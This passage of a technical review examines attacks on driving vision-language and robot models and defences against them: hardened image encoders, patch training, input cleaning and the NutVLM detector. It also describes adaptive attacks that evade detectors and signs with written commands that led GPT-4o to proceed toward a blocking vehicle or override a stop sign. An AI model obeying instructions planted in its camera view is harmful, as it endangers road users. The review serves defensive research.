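The table shows accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images of ordinary scenes, and TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the image. All the encoders except the original were trained at 2/255.

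| Encoder in LLaVA | Scenes: clean | at 2/255 | at 4/255 | Text: clean | at 2/255 | at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| CARE | 66.7 | 43.1 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 9.5 |
| AdPO | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 24.2 | 17.6 |

AdPO has the best scores under attack and loses only about one or two points on clean images. The others lose more, especially on tasks that require reading text. CARE loses over a quarter of the original model's accuracy on these tasks, which is a serious problem for a driving model that has to read signs.

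The comparison between AdPO and CARE is less reliable than it looks in the table, because neither team tested the other's method. Their papers also report identical scores, to the decimal, for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE. These baseline scores were probably carried over from earlier work, since both teams say they attacked 500 randomly chosen images and independent runs would almost certainly have differed slightly. If so, a small difference in how each team ran its attack could affect the new methods' lead over the baselines.

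Liu and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to produce chosen sentences, such as a false earthquake warning, using a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 10,000 search steps per image. The attack succeeded in all 100 attempts with the original encoder, 3 with FARE and none with AdPO. With so few attempts, the true success rate against AdPO could still be as high as about 3%, so this test doesn't show that AdPO is more robust than FARE.

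### A robot model trained on changing patches

All the encoders above were trained on faint noise, which a roadside attacker cannot use. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder against adversarial patches. They used OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction.

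The EDPA attack pastes a 50-by-50-pixel patch into a 224-by-224 image, covering about 5% of it. The attacker needs the vision encoder's parameters but not the language model's. The attacker searches for a patch that moves the image's vectors away from their clean values and changes how similar they are to the vectors of the words in the instruction.

The defence resembles FARE, with two loss terms of equal weight:

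$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\|f_\theta(x) - f_{org}(x)\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|f_\theta(x\oplus\delta) - f_{org}(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $x \oplus \delta$ is the image with the patch pasted in. The first term keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to the original encoder's, and the second trains it to ignore the patch. FARE needs no separate clean term because its permitted perturbations include zero noise, which leaves the image unchanged. A patch always replaces part of the image, so the clean image needs its own term.

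Training begins with a patch of random colours. At each step, the colours are adjusted slightly to disrupt the encoder as much as possible, and the encoder then trains on images containing the patch. The same patch is reused for the next batch, so the search takes one step per batch instead of ten. Every 1,000 steps, the program replaces the patch with a new random one so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one pattern.

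Xu and colleagues tested the model in simulation on four sets of ten tasks, with 50 attempts at each task and three random seeds. UADA and UPA are older patch attacks that use the whole model and are meant to push the arm's movements off course. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed, before and after hardening. The averages are over the four sets.

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
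|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 → 17.9 | 12.0 → 17.3 | 26.9 → 22.8 | 48.1 → 49.0 | 25.3 → 26.8 |
| Random colours | 34.8 → 19.4 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 |
| UADA | 98.9 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 99.6 → 97.4 | 97.4 → 78.3 |
| UPA | 99.1 → 46.6 | 92.1 → 43.9 | 98.9 → 68.3 | 99.6 → 86.7 | 97.4 → 61.4 |
| EDPA | 100 → 39.4 | 100 → 58.6 | 100 → 73.9 | 100 → 91.2 | 100 → 65.8 |

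Random patches became almost harmless to the hardened model, which would help with ordinary stickers and dirt. The model was only partly protected against adversarial patches. It also did better against UADA and UPA, which were not used in its training, but under UADA it still failed more than 90% of attempts in two of the four sets.

The reported failure rate on clean inputs rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but the change varied between task sets. Failures rose by 3.8, 5.3 and 0.9 points in three sets and fell by 4.1 in the Goal set, which gives an average increase of about 1.5 points. The largest rise was in the Object set, from 12.0% to 17.3%, a relative increase of 44% and much more than the variation between seeds. Improvement at one kind of task doesn't make up for new failures at another, so a driving test should report results for each type of scene separately.

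Xu and colleagues don't say whether they optimised new patches against the hardened encoder. If they reused patches made for the original one, an adaptive attacker could probably cause more failures, because no patch in training lasted more than 1,000 steps before the reset, while the search for an attack patch can run for 50,000. A new long search against the hardened encoder would show whether this is the case.

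The loss also causes a problem when a patch covers an important object, because it trains the encoder to output the vectors of the scene as if the object were visible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder. A driving model that uses it might guess what is behind a poster, when it would be safer to treat that part of the view as unknown.

Starting with a different model may help more than hardening the original one. Without any adversarial training, another robot model, π0, failed in about 46% of attempts under EDPA, compared with 66% for the hardened OpenVLA. π0 uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, and its early training included images from such cameras. Varied camera views might also make driving models more robust, but π0 and OpenVLA differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

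### Hardening every stage of a driving model

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training to two driving models, UniAD and VAD, neither of which includes a language model. UniAD has connected modules that track vehicles, map the road, forecast motion, predict which areas will be occupied and plan a path. The team describes its work as the first on adversarial training for end-to-end driving, although Deng and colleagues had already tried it on steering networks.

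Attacking only the camera image might leave the later modules poorly trained, so the method also adds adversarial noise to the information passing between modules. Every search tries to raise the sum of all the modules' losses. During training, the program compares how quickly each module's loss is falling and gives more weight to the ones that lag behind. For module $j$, it calculates

$$R_j^t = \frac{L_j^{t-1}}{L_j^{t-2}}, \qquad \gamma_j^t = \exp\!\left(\frac{R_j^t - \bar{R}^t}{\sigma_{R^t}}\right)$$

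where $\bar{R}^t$ and $\sigma_{R^t}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios across modules. The program rescales the $\gamma$ values so that they average 1, then blends them with the previous weights every 100 batches.

Training UniAD for one pass through the data took a full day on eight data-centre graphics cards, so Zhang and colleagues started from the already trained model and made three passes. Two more passes would have reduced the planning error under a standard attack only from 1.72 to 1.68 metres.

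The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path, before and after hardening. The planning attack, which the team designed to test its own defence, adds noise to the image and inside the model with the sole aim of worsening the planned path.

| Attack | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 → 1.28 | 0.73 → 1.08 |
| Five gradient steps | 2.43 → 1.72 | 0.93 → 0.89 |
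| AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks | 2.55 → 1.78 | 1.35 → 1.24 |
| Planning attack | 5.97 → 2.48 | 1.95 → 1.59 |

Hardening reduces UniAD's error by 0.77 metres under AutoAttack but increases it by 0.20 metres without an attack. It therefore lowers average error only if attackers alter more than about a fifth of the images. For VAD, the threshold is about three quarters. As with smoothing, these thresholds make hardening look worse than it is, because large errors matter most. Even so, a developer would probably have little reason to harden VAD this way.

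The hardened VAD model's error is oddly lower under the five-step attack (0.89 metres) than with no attack (1.08 metres), and it falls as low as 0.72 metres under attacks transferred from other models. These attacks raise the combined loss of all the modules, so one could improve the path by accident, but that seems unlikely to happen so consistently. The no-attack figure may be a misprint, since 1.08 is also UniAD's no-attack error before hardening. If so, hardening could have raised VAD's no-attack error by much less than the reported figures suggest.

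The planning attack is a hard test because the attacker knows the defence and can write into the model's internal data, which is more access than someone altering the camera feed would have. UniAD's error is 2.48 metres under this attack and 1.78 metres under AutoAttack, so a defence can look stronger when the attack targets the model's general loss instead of trying to cause dangerous driving.

### Augmentation is not the same as adversarial training

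Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, found the same thing when they attacked four newer planners, which score a fixed list of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. The attack pushes the choice towards paths where the car drives forward without regard to traffic, drifts sideways or brakes suddenly. It did more damage than earlier attacks that used the same noise limit but were designed only to raise the model's training loss.

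One of the planners, GTRS-Aug, was trained with augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training data. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this partly protects its encoder from patches. They don't describe the augmentation as adversarial training, so it may have involved only ordinary changes to the images. The tests also used no printed patches. A program pasted simulated ones onto pictures of nearby vehicles, covering half of each vehicle's outline.

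The evidence for protection is weak even on those terms. On one recorded drive, the patch lowered GTRS-Aug's driving score by 10.2%, compared with 15.2% to 26.2% for the other planners. The collision rates for that drive are all multiples of one twelfth, so it probably contained about twelve scenes, and GTRS-Aug had one more collision with the patch than without it. Across all the drives tested, its score fell by 7.4%, more than for two of the other three planners, and its collision rate rose from 2.6% to 9.1%.

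Noise added directly to the front camera image did far more damage. With the noise limited to 8/255, GTRS-Aug's score fell by 72.9% and its collision rate rose from 9.5% to 45% of scenes. On a smaller set of scenes, a limit of 2/255 raised collisions from about 11% to 30%. Augmentation may still help with bad weather or dirty lenses, but these results give no reason to treat it as a defence against an adversary.

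### Why accuracy on ordinary images falls

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer for every image within the permitted limit, and some of those images look like different scenes. Suppose a worn lane marking at dusk is six brightness levels lighter than the road around it. With a limit of 4/255, an attacker can erase the marking by darkening it three levels and lightening the road by three. Training on such images makes the model learn not to rely on markings that faint, even in unaltered images.

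A limit of 2/255 would leave a difference of at least two levels, so the model could still learn to use it. This helps explain why clean accuracy tends to fall as the training limit rises. On the 13 datasets outside its training data, FARE's clean accuracy falls from 67.0% to 61.1% when the training limit rises from 2/255 to 4/255.

The accuracy loss depends on the training method as well as the limit. AdPO loses much less accuracy than FARE at the same limit, and OpenVLA even improved on one set of tasks after hardening. Better training can therefore recover part of the loss. But a model that relies on details faint enough for an attacker to erase remains vulnerable to their removal.

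Faint details may matter most in driving. A pedestrian far ahead at night, for example, covers few pixels and differs little from the background. Average accuracy on photographs reveals almost nothing about how well an encoder handles such cases, so a carmaker would need to test them directly before installing a hardened encoder.

### Protection for the threat used in training

A hardened model mainly resists attacks similar to the ones it was trained on. The FARE encoder trained at a noise limit of 2/255 had 46.1% ImageNet accuracy under attacks at that limit, but only 16.6% when the attack limit doubled to 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised the lower figure to 33.3%, but reduced accuracy on clean images, as described above. Deng and colleagues' steering networks also resisted some kinds of attack better than others.

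The jump from faint noise to patches, which can change each pixel by any amount, is even bigger. None of the noise-trained encoders above was tested on patches, and Xu and colleagues report results for their hardened encoder at only one patch size. A carmaker worried about posters would need to train and test on posters of different sizes, seen from different distances and angles.

### Words and numbers remain exposed

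Hardening the image encoder does not protect against attacks on a model's other inputs. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Robustness in Both Domains* for CLIP, which also has a text encoder. They trained the text encoder with LEAF, a version of FARE's objective in which the attacker may change one character of a sentence.

Text can't be adjusted gradually the way pixel brightness can, so the inner search tries random edits. It tests a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that changes the encoder's output most, and then tries 50 random characters there. This took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search. In a trial on a smaller version of CLIP, the faster search produced almost the same robustness, 59.8% compared with 60.2%.

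The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where the attacker adds noise of up to 2/255, and on sorting news articles by topic, where the attacker changes one character.

| Hardened encoder | Images: clean (%) | Images: attacked (%) | News: clean (%) | News: attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image only | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text only | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
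| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Each encoder protects only its own input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that change the image and the text together, and they warn that these might still work.

A hardened CLIP text encoder would do little to protect most driving VLMs, which use CLIP only for images and pass the prompt straight to the language model. Predictors built on Llama 2 have no CLIP encoder. Hardening the image encoder doesn't protect against a false instruction printed on a poster, because an encoder that preserves the meaning of a clean image will also preserve the meaning of clearly printed text.

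Numbers also need a different objective from LEAF's. A misspelled word usually keeps its meaning, so it makes sense to train the encoder to ignore the misspelling. But changing one digit can turn 85 km/h into 35 km/h, and a predictor should respond to that difference. Training it to keep its output constant would teach it to ignore other cars' speeds.

### Testing the method on a driving language model

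None of the experiments above hardens a driving VLM, a driving VLA or a text-based predictor. The evidence comes separately from a general VLM, a robot arm and a driving model without language. A direct test would have to harden a driving system that uses a language model.

For a camera-based model, the training would have to include patches that stay fixed in the scene while the car approaches, since a real poster appears in many consecutive frames. The test would need new patches, optimised for longer than any used in training and against the whole finished model, including both the encoder and the language model. Comparison with a control model given the same amount of extra training on clean data would show how much of any change came from training on the attacks. The score should be the planned path or the collision rate, because even a small change in the encoder's vectors can alter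 the manoeuvre. Adversarial training of a separate traffic-sign classifier is a smaller job, but it protects only that classifier's outputs.

A text-based predictor is simpler to attack, and Wang and Liu's setup already includes the scenes and the permitted changes. For each training scene, the inner search would alter one neighbour's speed or distance by up to 10% and keep the version for which the predictor gives the recorded outcome the lowest probability. The recorded outcome is still the correct answer because falsifying a number doesn't change what the vehicle did next.

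The added computation looks manageable. The program can score a candidate prompt in a single forward pass, using the model's probability for the recorded answer instead of generating a new one. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, scoring 50 candidates per scene would multiply the computation for training by about 18. Using fewer candidates and scoring them together, as in LEAF, would reduce this.

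Wang and Liu's early-stopped and reasoning models would be useful comparisons, as would a model trained on random 10% changes, which requires almost no extra computation. The test should also include changes of 20% and 30%, and cases where two values are falsified at once, to show how far the protection extends beyond the attacks used in training.

Recall on left lane changes three or four seconds ahead would be the most important result to watch. Those forecasts depend most on the neighbours' speeds and distances, and adversarial training would make the model rely less on those values. The adversarially trained model might raise fewer false alarms under attack but miss more cars that are about to pull out, even when none of the data has been tampered with.

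## Detecting and repairing altered camera images

Hardening an encoder requires retraining and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. A carmaker can instead leave the model unchanged and process images before the model receives them. The simplest defences clean every frame the same way. NutVLM (February 2026), a defence for driving VLMs, first checks each image for signs of an attack and treats only the suspicious ones.

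### What cleaning removes

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns. If the step size is 40, a pattern of strength 12 rounds to zero and disappears. This rounding can remove faint adversarial noise, which often consists of fine patterns, but it can also remove the fine patterns that make up small letters on a sign or the outline of a distant cyclist.

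Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value among itself and its eight neighbours. This removes any single pixel that is much brighter or darker than its surroundings. It also removes lines one pixel wide, because such a line fills only three of the nine pixels, so it may erase a lane marking or signpost far ahead.

Bit-depth reduction lowers the number of brightness levels in an image. With 16 levels instead of 256, each new level spans 16 old ones, so noise that shifts a pixel by four old levels has no effect about three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, the pixel crosses a boundary and changes by a full new level. The worn lane marking in the previous section, six old levels lighter than the road, would merge with the road about 60% of the time.

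Total-variation minimisation (TVM) looks for a new image $z$ that stays close to the original $x$ but varies less from pixel to pixel:

$$\min_z\; \|z-x\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i\sim j} |z_i - z_j|$$

The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Large flat areas with a few sharp edges keep the sum low, while fine texture raises it. The method therefore removes small print and other fine detail along with the noise.

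None of these methods is suited to patches. A patch can be as large and high-contrast as a real sign, so a filter strong enough to erase the patch would also erase the sign. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also describes denoising and rescaling as less effective against patches.

### Cleaning tested on a driving model

NutVLM's developers compared several cleaning methods on Dolphins, a VLM that answers questions about driving videos. The attacked images came from the CADA benchmark, published in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). CADA's levels run from 0 (unaltered) to 4 (the strongest attack).

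The final score covers six kinds of question. For each kind, it averages the accuracy of the answers, their similarity in wording to a reference answer, and a grade from a GPT model. The table also includes NRP, a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise.

| Treatment of the image | No attack | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.03 | 40.86 |
| JPEG compression | 43.20 | 39.25 |
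| Total-variation minimisation | 38.15 | 34.20 |
| Median smoothing | 45.25 | 40.05 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 45.10 | 40.60 |
| NRP | 45.55 | 40.75 |

At the strongest level, every cleaning method scored lower than no cleaning. Wang and colleagues had tested the same kinds of cleaning against their attack and blamed the poor results on lost image information. That explanation fits TVM, which lowers the score on unaltered images by almost seven points. It fits median smoothing less well, because median smoothing hardly changes that score. The harmful part of the noise probably passes through the median filter.

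The score for bit-depth reduction overstates how well the method would work in a car. The test used it as a detector, and the program could replace a flagged image with the clean original, which a car would not have. Even so, the score was no better than without a defence, so the detector probably recognised few of the attacks.

### How NutVLM sorts images

NutVLM's detector, NutNet++, extends an earlier patch detector called NutNet. Both use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. The program divides each image into blocks and measures how badly the network rebuilds each one. In its simplest form, the error for block $b$ is

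$$e_b = \|x_b - \hat{x}_b\|_2^2$$

where $x_b$ is the block and $\hat{x}_b$ is the rebuilt version. The network has learned to rebuild road surfaces, sky and cars, so an adversarial pattern should produce a larger error. It needs no examples of attacks, which gives it a chance of catching new ones.

NutVLM then uses three measures to decide what to do. An anomaly score measures how unusual the image is, and a patch score separates local patterns from noise spread over the whole picture. The last measure is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the text prompt. The rules are:

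- If the anomaly score is at most 0.2 and the patch score at most 0.03, the image and the prompt pass through unchanged.
- If the patch score is above 0.03, the program masks the suspicious region. A patch score above 0.02 is enough when the anomaly score is also above 0.2.
- If the anomaly score is above 0.2 and the patch score is at most 0.02, the program treats the image as globally perturbed. It corrects the prompt only if the similarity between image and prompt is below 0.2.

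The similarity test may be unreliable for driving questions. A question like "What is the weather like?" doesn't describe a rainy street the way a caption would, so the similarity could be low even for an unaltered image.

The rules also send each image to only one treatment. If an attacker combines a patch with global noise, the program may mask the patch and leave the noise, because a masked image never reaches the prompt correction.

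### Grey masks and the signs beneath them

Masking paints the flagged region grey. On questions about traffic signs, it raised Dolphins' GPT grade from 50.86 to 53.64 at the strongest patch level. Averaged over all five levels, including clean images, the grade rose from 52.48 to 56.31. This is the best evidence for NutVLM on the driving model, though the scores are somewhat erratic. The defended model scored higher with the weakest patches (58.82) than with no patch (56.07).

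The developers also tried covering the patch with a warning symbol. This lowered the average to 49.18, which is worse than the average with the patch left visible. They suggest that the symbol distracts the model and belongs on the driver's display.

Masking a patch does not recover what the patch hides. If a sticker covers one corner of a stop sign, the model may still recognise the red octagon around a grey square. If it covers the first digit of a speed limit, the rest of the sign is of little use. If a poster covers the whole sign, masking removes the false sign but does not restore the real one, so the car may still drive through a junction where it should stop. The developers report that masking helps less as patches get larger.

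A detector error can do the same damage without an attack. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, another patch detector, tended to mistake people for patches in photographs of real scenes, and masking a person hides them from the model. An attacker might exploit this by surrounding a genuine sign with a pattern that triggers the detector, so that the defence erases the sign. A safer design would pass on the mask's position and treat that area as unseen rather than empty.

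### Correcting the prompt

For global noise, NutVLM leaves the image alone and adds words to the question. It begins with CLIP's vector for the original prompt, $e_{init}$, and adjusts a copy $e$ to reduce

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde I}\big[1-\cos(E_{img}(\tilde I),\, e)\big] + 0.1\,\|e-e_{init}\|_2^2$$

Here $E_{img}$ is CLIP's image encoder and $\tilde I$ is a randomly altered copy of the attacked image. The first term moves the prompt's vector towards the image's vector, and the second keeps it close to the original question. After three steps, a linear mapping converts the result into the driving model's vocabulary space, and the program appends the nearest word fragments to the prompt. In one example, the appended text includes "pleasedel" and "remncar", followed by three exclamation marks.

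A weakness of the design is that it uses CLIP as the trusted expert. Wang and colleagues built their attack on CLIP and relied on it transferring to driving models to mislead them. If the noise has changed CLIP's interpretation of the scene, the first term moves the prompt towards that false interpretation. The random alterations may weaken the noise, but the developers don't measure how much.

The adjustment is also very small. The step size is 0.005, and the gradient of the cosine term can't exceed 1 for a vector of length one, so three plain gradient steps move the vector by at most 0.015, or less than one degree. Unless the code uses a different kind of step, the added fragments probably depend almost entirely on the question rather than the image. Adding the same fragments to every prompt, with no detector or optimisation, would be an easy way to test this.

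A comparison of treatments also gives little support to the prompt correction. Under global noise, its reported average over the five levels is 44.99, slightly above 44.80 for grey masking. But that average uses 46.83 at level 1, which is the level 0 score repeated. With the level 1 score of 45.71 from the main results, the average falls to 44.77, just below grey masking. At the strongest level, masking scores 42.37 and the prompt correction scores 41.74.

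### Does the final score improve?

The paper reports a gain of 0.88 points at the strongest noise level, from 40.86 to 41.74. It also gives separate scores for the six kinds of question. Their average should equal the final score, but for the undefended model it doesn't at two noise levels.

| Attack level | No defence, reported | No defence, average of the six scores | With NutVLM, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
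| 0 | 45.03 | 45.03 | 46.83 |
| 1 | 45.52 | 45.52 | 45.71 |
| 2 | 43.58 | 43.86 | 44.97 |
| 3 | 43.56 | 43.56 | 44.59 |
| 4 | 40.86 | 41.98 | 41.74 |

If the six scores are right, NutVLM lowers the result at the strongest level by about a quarter of a point. But the error may be in the six scores, since four of the five cleaning methods tested score between 39 and 41 at that level, which is consistent with the reported 40.86. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether the six scores are right.

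The defence also raises the score on unaltered images by 1.80 points, a larger gain than at any attack level. From no attack to the strongest attack, the defended model loses 5.09 points, compared with 4.17 for the undefended model on the reported figures or 3.05 on the recalculated ones. Either way, the defence doesn't make Dolphins less sensitive to this attack. It seems to improve the answers a little in general, perhaps because the extra fragments change their wording.

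The separate scores show where the defence helps and where it does harm.

| Question | No attack, no defence | Strongest noise, no defence | Strongest noise, NutVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 47.75 | 35.40 | 38.50 |
| Traffic lights | 62.20 | 59.03 | 54.77 |
| Time of day | 36.79 | 40.47 | 45.28 |
| Type of scene | 47.45 | 46.69 | 47.03 |
| Objects | 37.04 | 33.82 | 35.84 |
| Detailed description | 38.96 | 36.44 | 28.96 |

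The attack does most of its damage on weather, where NutVLM recovers about a quarter of the loss. NutVLM's largest gain is on time of day, which the attack had not harmed. It lowers the score on traffic lights by 4.26 points, more than the attack did, and on detailed descriptions by 7.48. A wrong answer about a traffic light matters far more for driving than one about the time of day, so an average that weights them equally is a poor measure of safety.

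The attack is also weaker here than in its original test, where Wang and colleagues reported that it lowered the score on Dolphins from 44.88 to 35.57. The two papers may have used different attack strengths or scored the answers differently. NutVLM's developers also chose the number of steps and the step size that gave the best score at the strongest level, so 41.74 is probably slightly too high.

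NutVLM did better with other attacks and models. A standard gradient attack cut Dolphins' score from 45.03 to 40.27, and NutVLM raised it to 45.90. On three general-purpose VLMs, the final score rose at every level of the benchmark, by 0.14 to 3.66 points. However, the listed successes also include three attacks that left the undefended Dolphins with a higher score than it had on clean images, so the improvements there cannot be counted as repairing damage.

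The 4.89% improvement on Dolphins claimed in the paper's abstract appears in none of the results tables. It is most likely the sum of two average gains, 1.06 points for global noise and 3.83 points for patches. Those tests use different questions and scoring, so the sum doesn't describe any improvement a user would see. Both averages also include results on unaltered images.

### Detection accuracy and false alarms

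On the driving benchmark, NutNet++ has an accuracy of 71.9% and an F1 of 73.9%, compared with 48.4% and 53.0% for the original NutNet. The benchmark has four attacked levels and one clean level. If the levels are the same size, a program that labeled every image as attacked would correctly classify 80% of images as attacked or clean, but it would wrongly flag every clean frame.

Much of the improvement may come from better thresholds, because the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose only from 76.4% to 79.9%. AUC is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one.

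NutVLM's developers attribute many of the detection errors to the weakest attack level, where the noise is hard to tell from a clean image. That would explain missed attacks but not false alarms on unaltered images. NutVLM changes neither the image nor the prompt when it finds nothing suspicious, yet turning it on changed the scores on clean images for all six kinds of question. Some false alarms must therefore have occurred, unless the scores vary a lot by chance. In the traffic-sign test, clean images scored 56.07 with masking and 51.96 with warning symbols, a difference that should arise only if some were flagged.

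On the road, even a much lower false-alarm rate adds up. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. A car that encounters one adversarial poster every 1,000 hours would have about 360,000 false alarms for each poster.

The software could wait for three flagged frames in a row before responding, which would add a delay of 0.2 seconds, or six metres at 108 km/h. Waiting helps with false alarms caused by random sensor noise, but much less with those caused by objects the autoencoder has never learned to rebuild. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an unusual advertisement that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again in the next frame. If errors were independent, waiting would reduce the false alarms to about one in 28 hours.

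A false alarm might do no harm if NutVLM responds by adding a few word fragments to the prompt, but if it responds with a grey mask, the effect depends on what the mask covers.

### What "adaptive" means in the NutVLM tests

NutVLM's gains all apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The paper calls the benchmark attack adaptive and treats it as a worst case, but the attack is not adaptive in the sense used in earlier sections. Wang and colleagues designed it for driving VLMs in general, with no defence in the search, and published it a year before NutVLM. The other attacks in the comparison also predate NutVLM, and the paper reports no search that includes the detector or the prompt correction.

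An adaptive attacker could look for noise or a patch that misleads the model while remaining easy to rebuild:

$$\max_\delta\; L(f(x+\delta),y) - \mu\sum_b e_b(x+\delta)$$

The second term penalises blocks with a large reconstruction error, and $\mu$ sets the balance between harm and concealment. The autoencoder is a neural network, so the attacker can compute gradients through it.

The closest evidence comes from tests of the original NutNet. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven patch defences on pedestrian detection, using white-box patches made for eleven object detectors. They scored the results by average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The average score was 30.74 without a defence and 76.53 with NutNet, the best result, ahead of PAD at 76.12 and NAPGuard at 75.94.

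The ranking of the defences changed under adaptive attacks. PAD remained largely unaffected, and DIFFender, which averages only 56.23 against ordinary patches, resisted better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness make it hard to optimise an attack. This is a weak reason for confidence, because it may be another case of obfuscated gradients. Zheng and colleagues give a stronger reason for confidence in two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, which detect patches by properties that make them effective. A patch that lacks those properties escapes detection but also does less harm.

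The same trade-off limits attempts to evade NutNet with patches that resemble ordinary pictures. Such patches should be easier for an autoencoder to rebuild, but in the pedestrian tests, two natural-looking kinds were weak attacks even without a defence, leaving average precision above 71. NutNet raised it to about 81. Against AdvPatch, a standard attack without such disguise, NutNet raised average precision from 33.89 to 72.32, so even with NutNet, pedestrians were harder to detect than under the disguised patches.

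The benchmark also suggests that NutVLM's detection figures may not reflect how well it protects a model. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the pedestrian detectors best despite being only average at locating patches. A mask may remove enough of the patch to stop the attack even if it misses the edges, and an accurate mask may hide the person behind the patch.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches from distances of up to nine metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch directly, which is how a driver usually sees a road sign. At 50 km/h, a car covers nine metres in about 0.65 seconds, so these tests are weak evidence of how the defences would perform at the distance where a car needs to recognise a sign.

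### Speed

The complete system processes 0.44 frames a second with the prompt correction and 0.46 without it. The correction adds about a tenth of a second to a response that already takes more than two seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 30 metres during one response, although the developers describe the inference speed as high. Most of the delay comes from the rest of the system, so speeding up the driving model would reduce it more than speeding up the defence.

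Detecting patches alone can be much quicker. In the pedestrian tests, NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, fast enough for ten frames a second. DIFFender took about 12 seconds and PAD about 32. Zheng and colleagues found these two defences harder to bypass, but both are far too slow for a moving car.

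## Filtering written instructions in the road scene

The patch detectors in the previous section flag patterns that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. A poster that reads "TURN RIGHT" is probably no harder to reconstruct than a shop sign, so the detectors are unlikely to flag it. A defence against written instructions therefore has to consider what the words mean and who put them there.

### Why words on a sign can act as a command

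A VLM processes the picture and the user's prompt together, and nothing in the input distinguishes the carmaker's words from those on a cardboard sign. Because the model has learned to follow written instructions, it may also follow those in the picture. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) reports that robot agents accept instructions written on a wall as legitimate commands.

An office assistant could ignore every instruction it finds in an image and do little harm, but a car has to obey signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenes that all contain the words "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign directs traffic around a roadblock, and ignoring it could cause a collision. In the second, the words are on a parking sign that is irrelevant to the route. In the third, an attacker has put the sign there to send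 the car off a cliff. A filter that examines only the words cannot distinguish between the three scenes.

### Signs and overlaid text in driving tests

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested a black-box attack that added signs with short commands to recorded street scenes, then put DriveLM's driving questions to two general-purpose VLMs, GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. On scenes not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. InternVL gave it 51.3% of the time with a sign, but also 33.1% of the time without one.

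Burbano and colleagues printed signs and photographed them from a small robotic vehicle while another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign and 87.8% with a sign on the vehicle in front. One of its explanations included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as evidence that it was safe. In another test, an added sign overrode a genuine stop sign. Commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so a filter based on a list of English words would miss some attacks. They tested no defence, and neither vision-language model they used had special training for driving.

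A competition held in spring 2026 used models built for driving. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe how 54 teams tried to make such models answer questions wrongly. Each scene consisted of six camera images taken at the same moment and a set of questions with reference answers. Teams could alter the images and add text to the end of the questions. The second round used 200 new scenes and two models: DriveLM-Agent, which the teams knew, and Dolphins, which the organisers kept hidden. The score for each question was

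$$(100 - G)\,\bar{S}\;0.99^{\,n}$$

Here $G$ is a language model's grade for the answer, $\bar{S}$ is the average similarity of the six images to the originals (1 means unchanged), and $n$ is the number of characters added to the question. A high score therefore required a wrong answer from images that still looked much like the originals.

Unaltered inputs scored 36.71, equivalent to an average grade of about 63. One team scored 60.63 by overlaying six short phrases about objects and risks on every image, covering about 8% of its area. Since the similarity can't exceed 1, the average grade must have fallen to about 39 or lower. Adding text to the questions instead scored only 37.84.

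The winning team scored 76.63 by blurring parts of the images and overlaying random strings of characters. A filter that looks for meaningful commands would find none in those strings.

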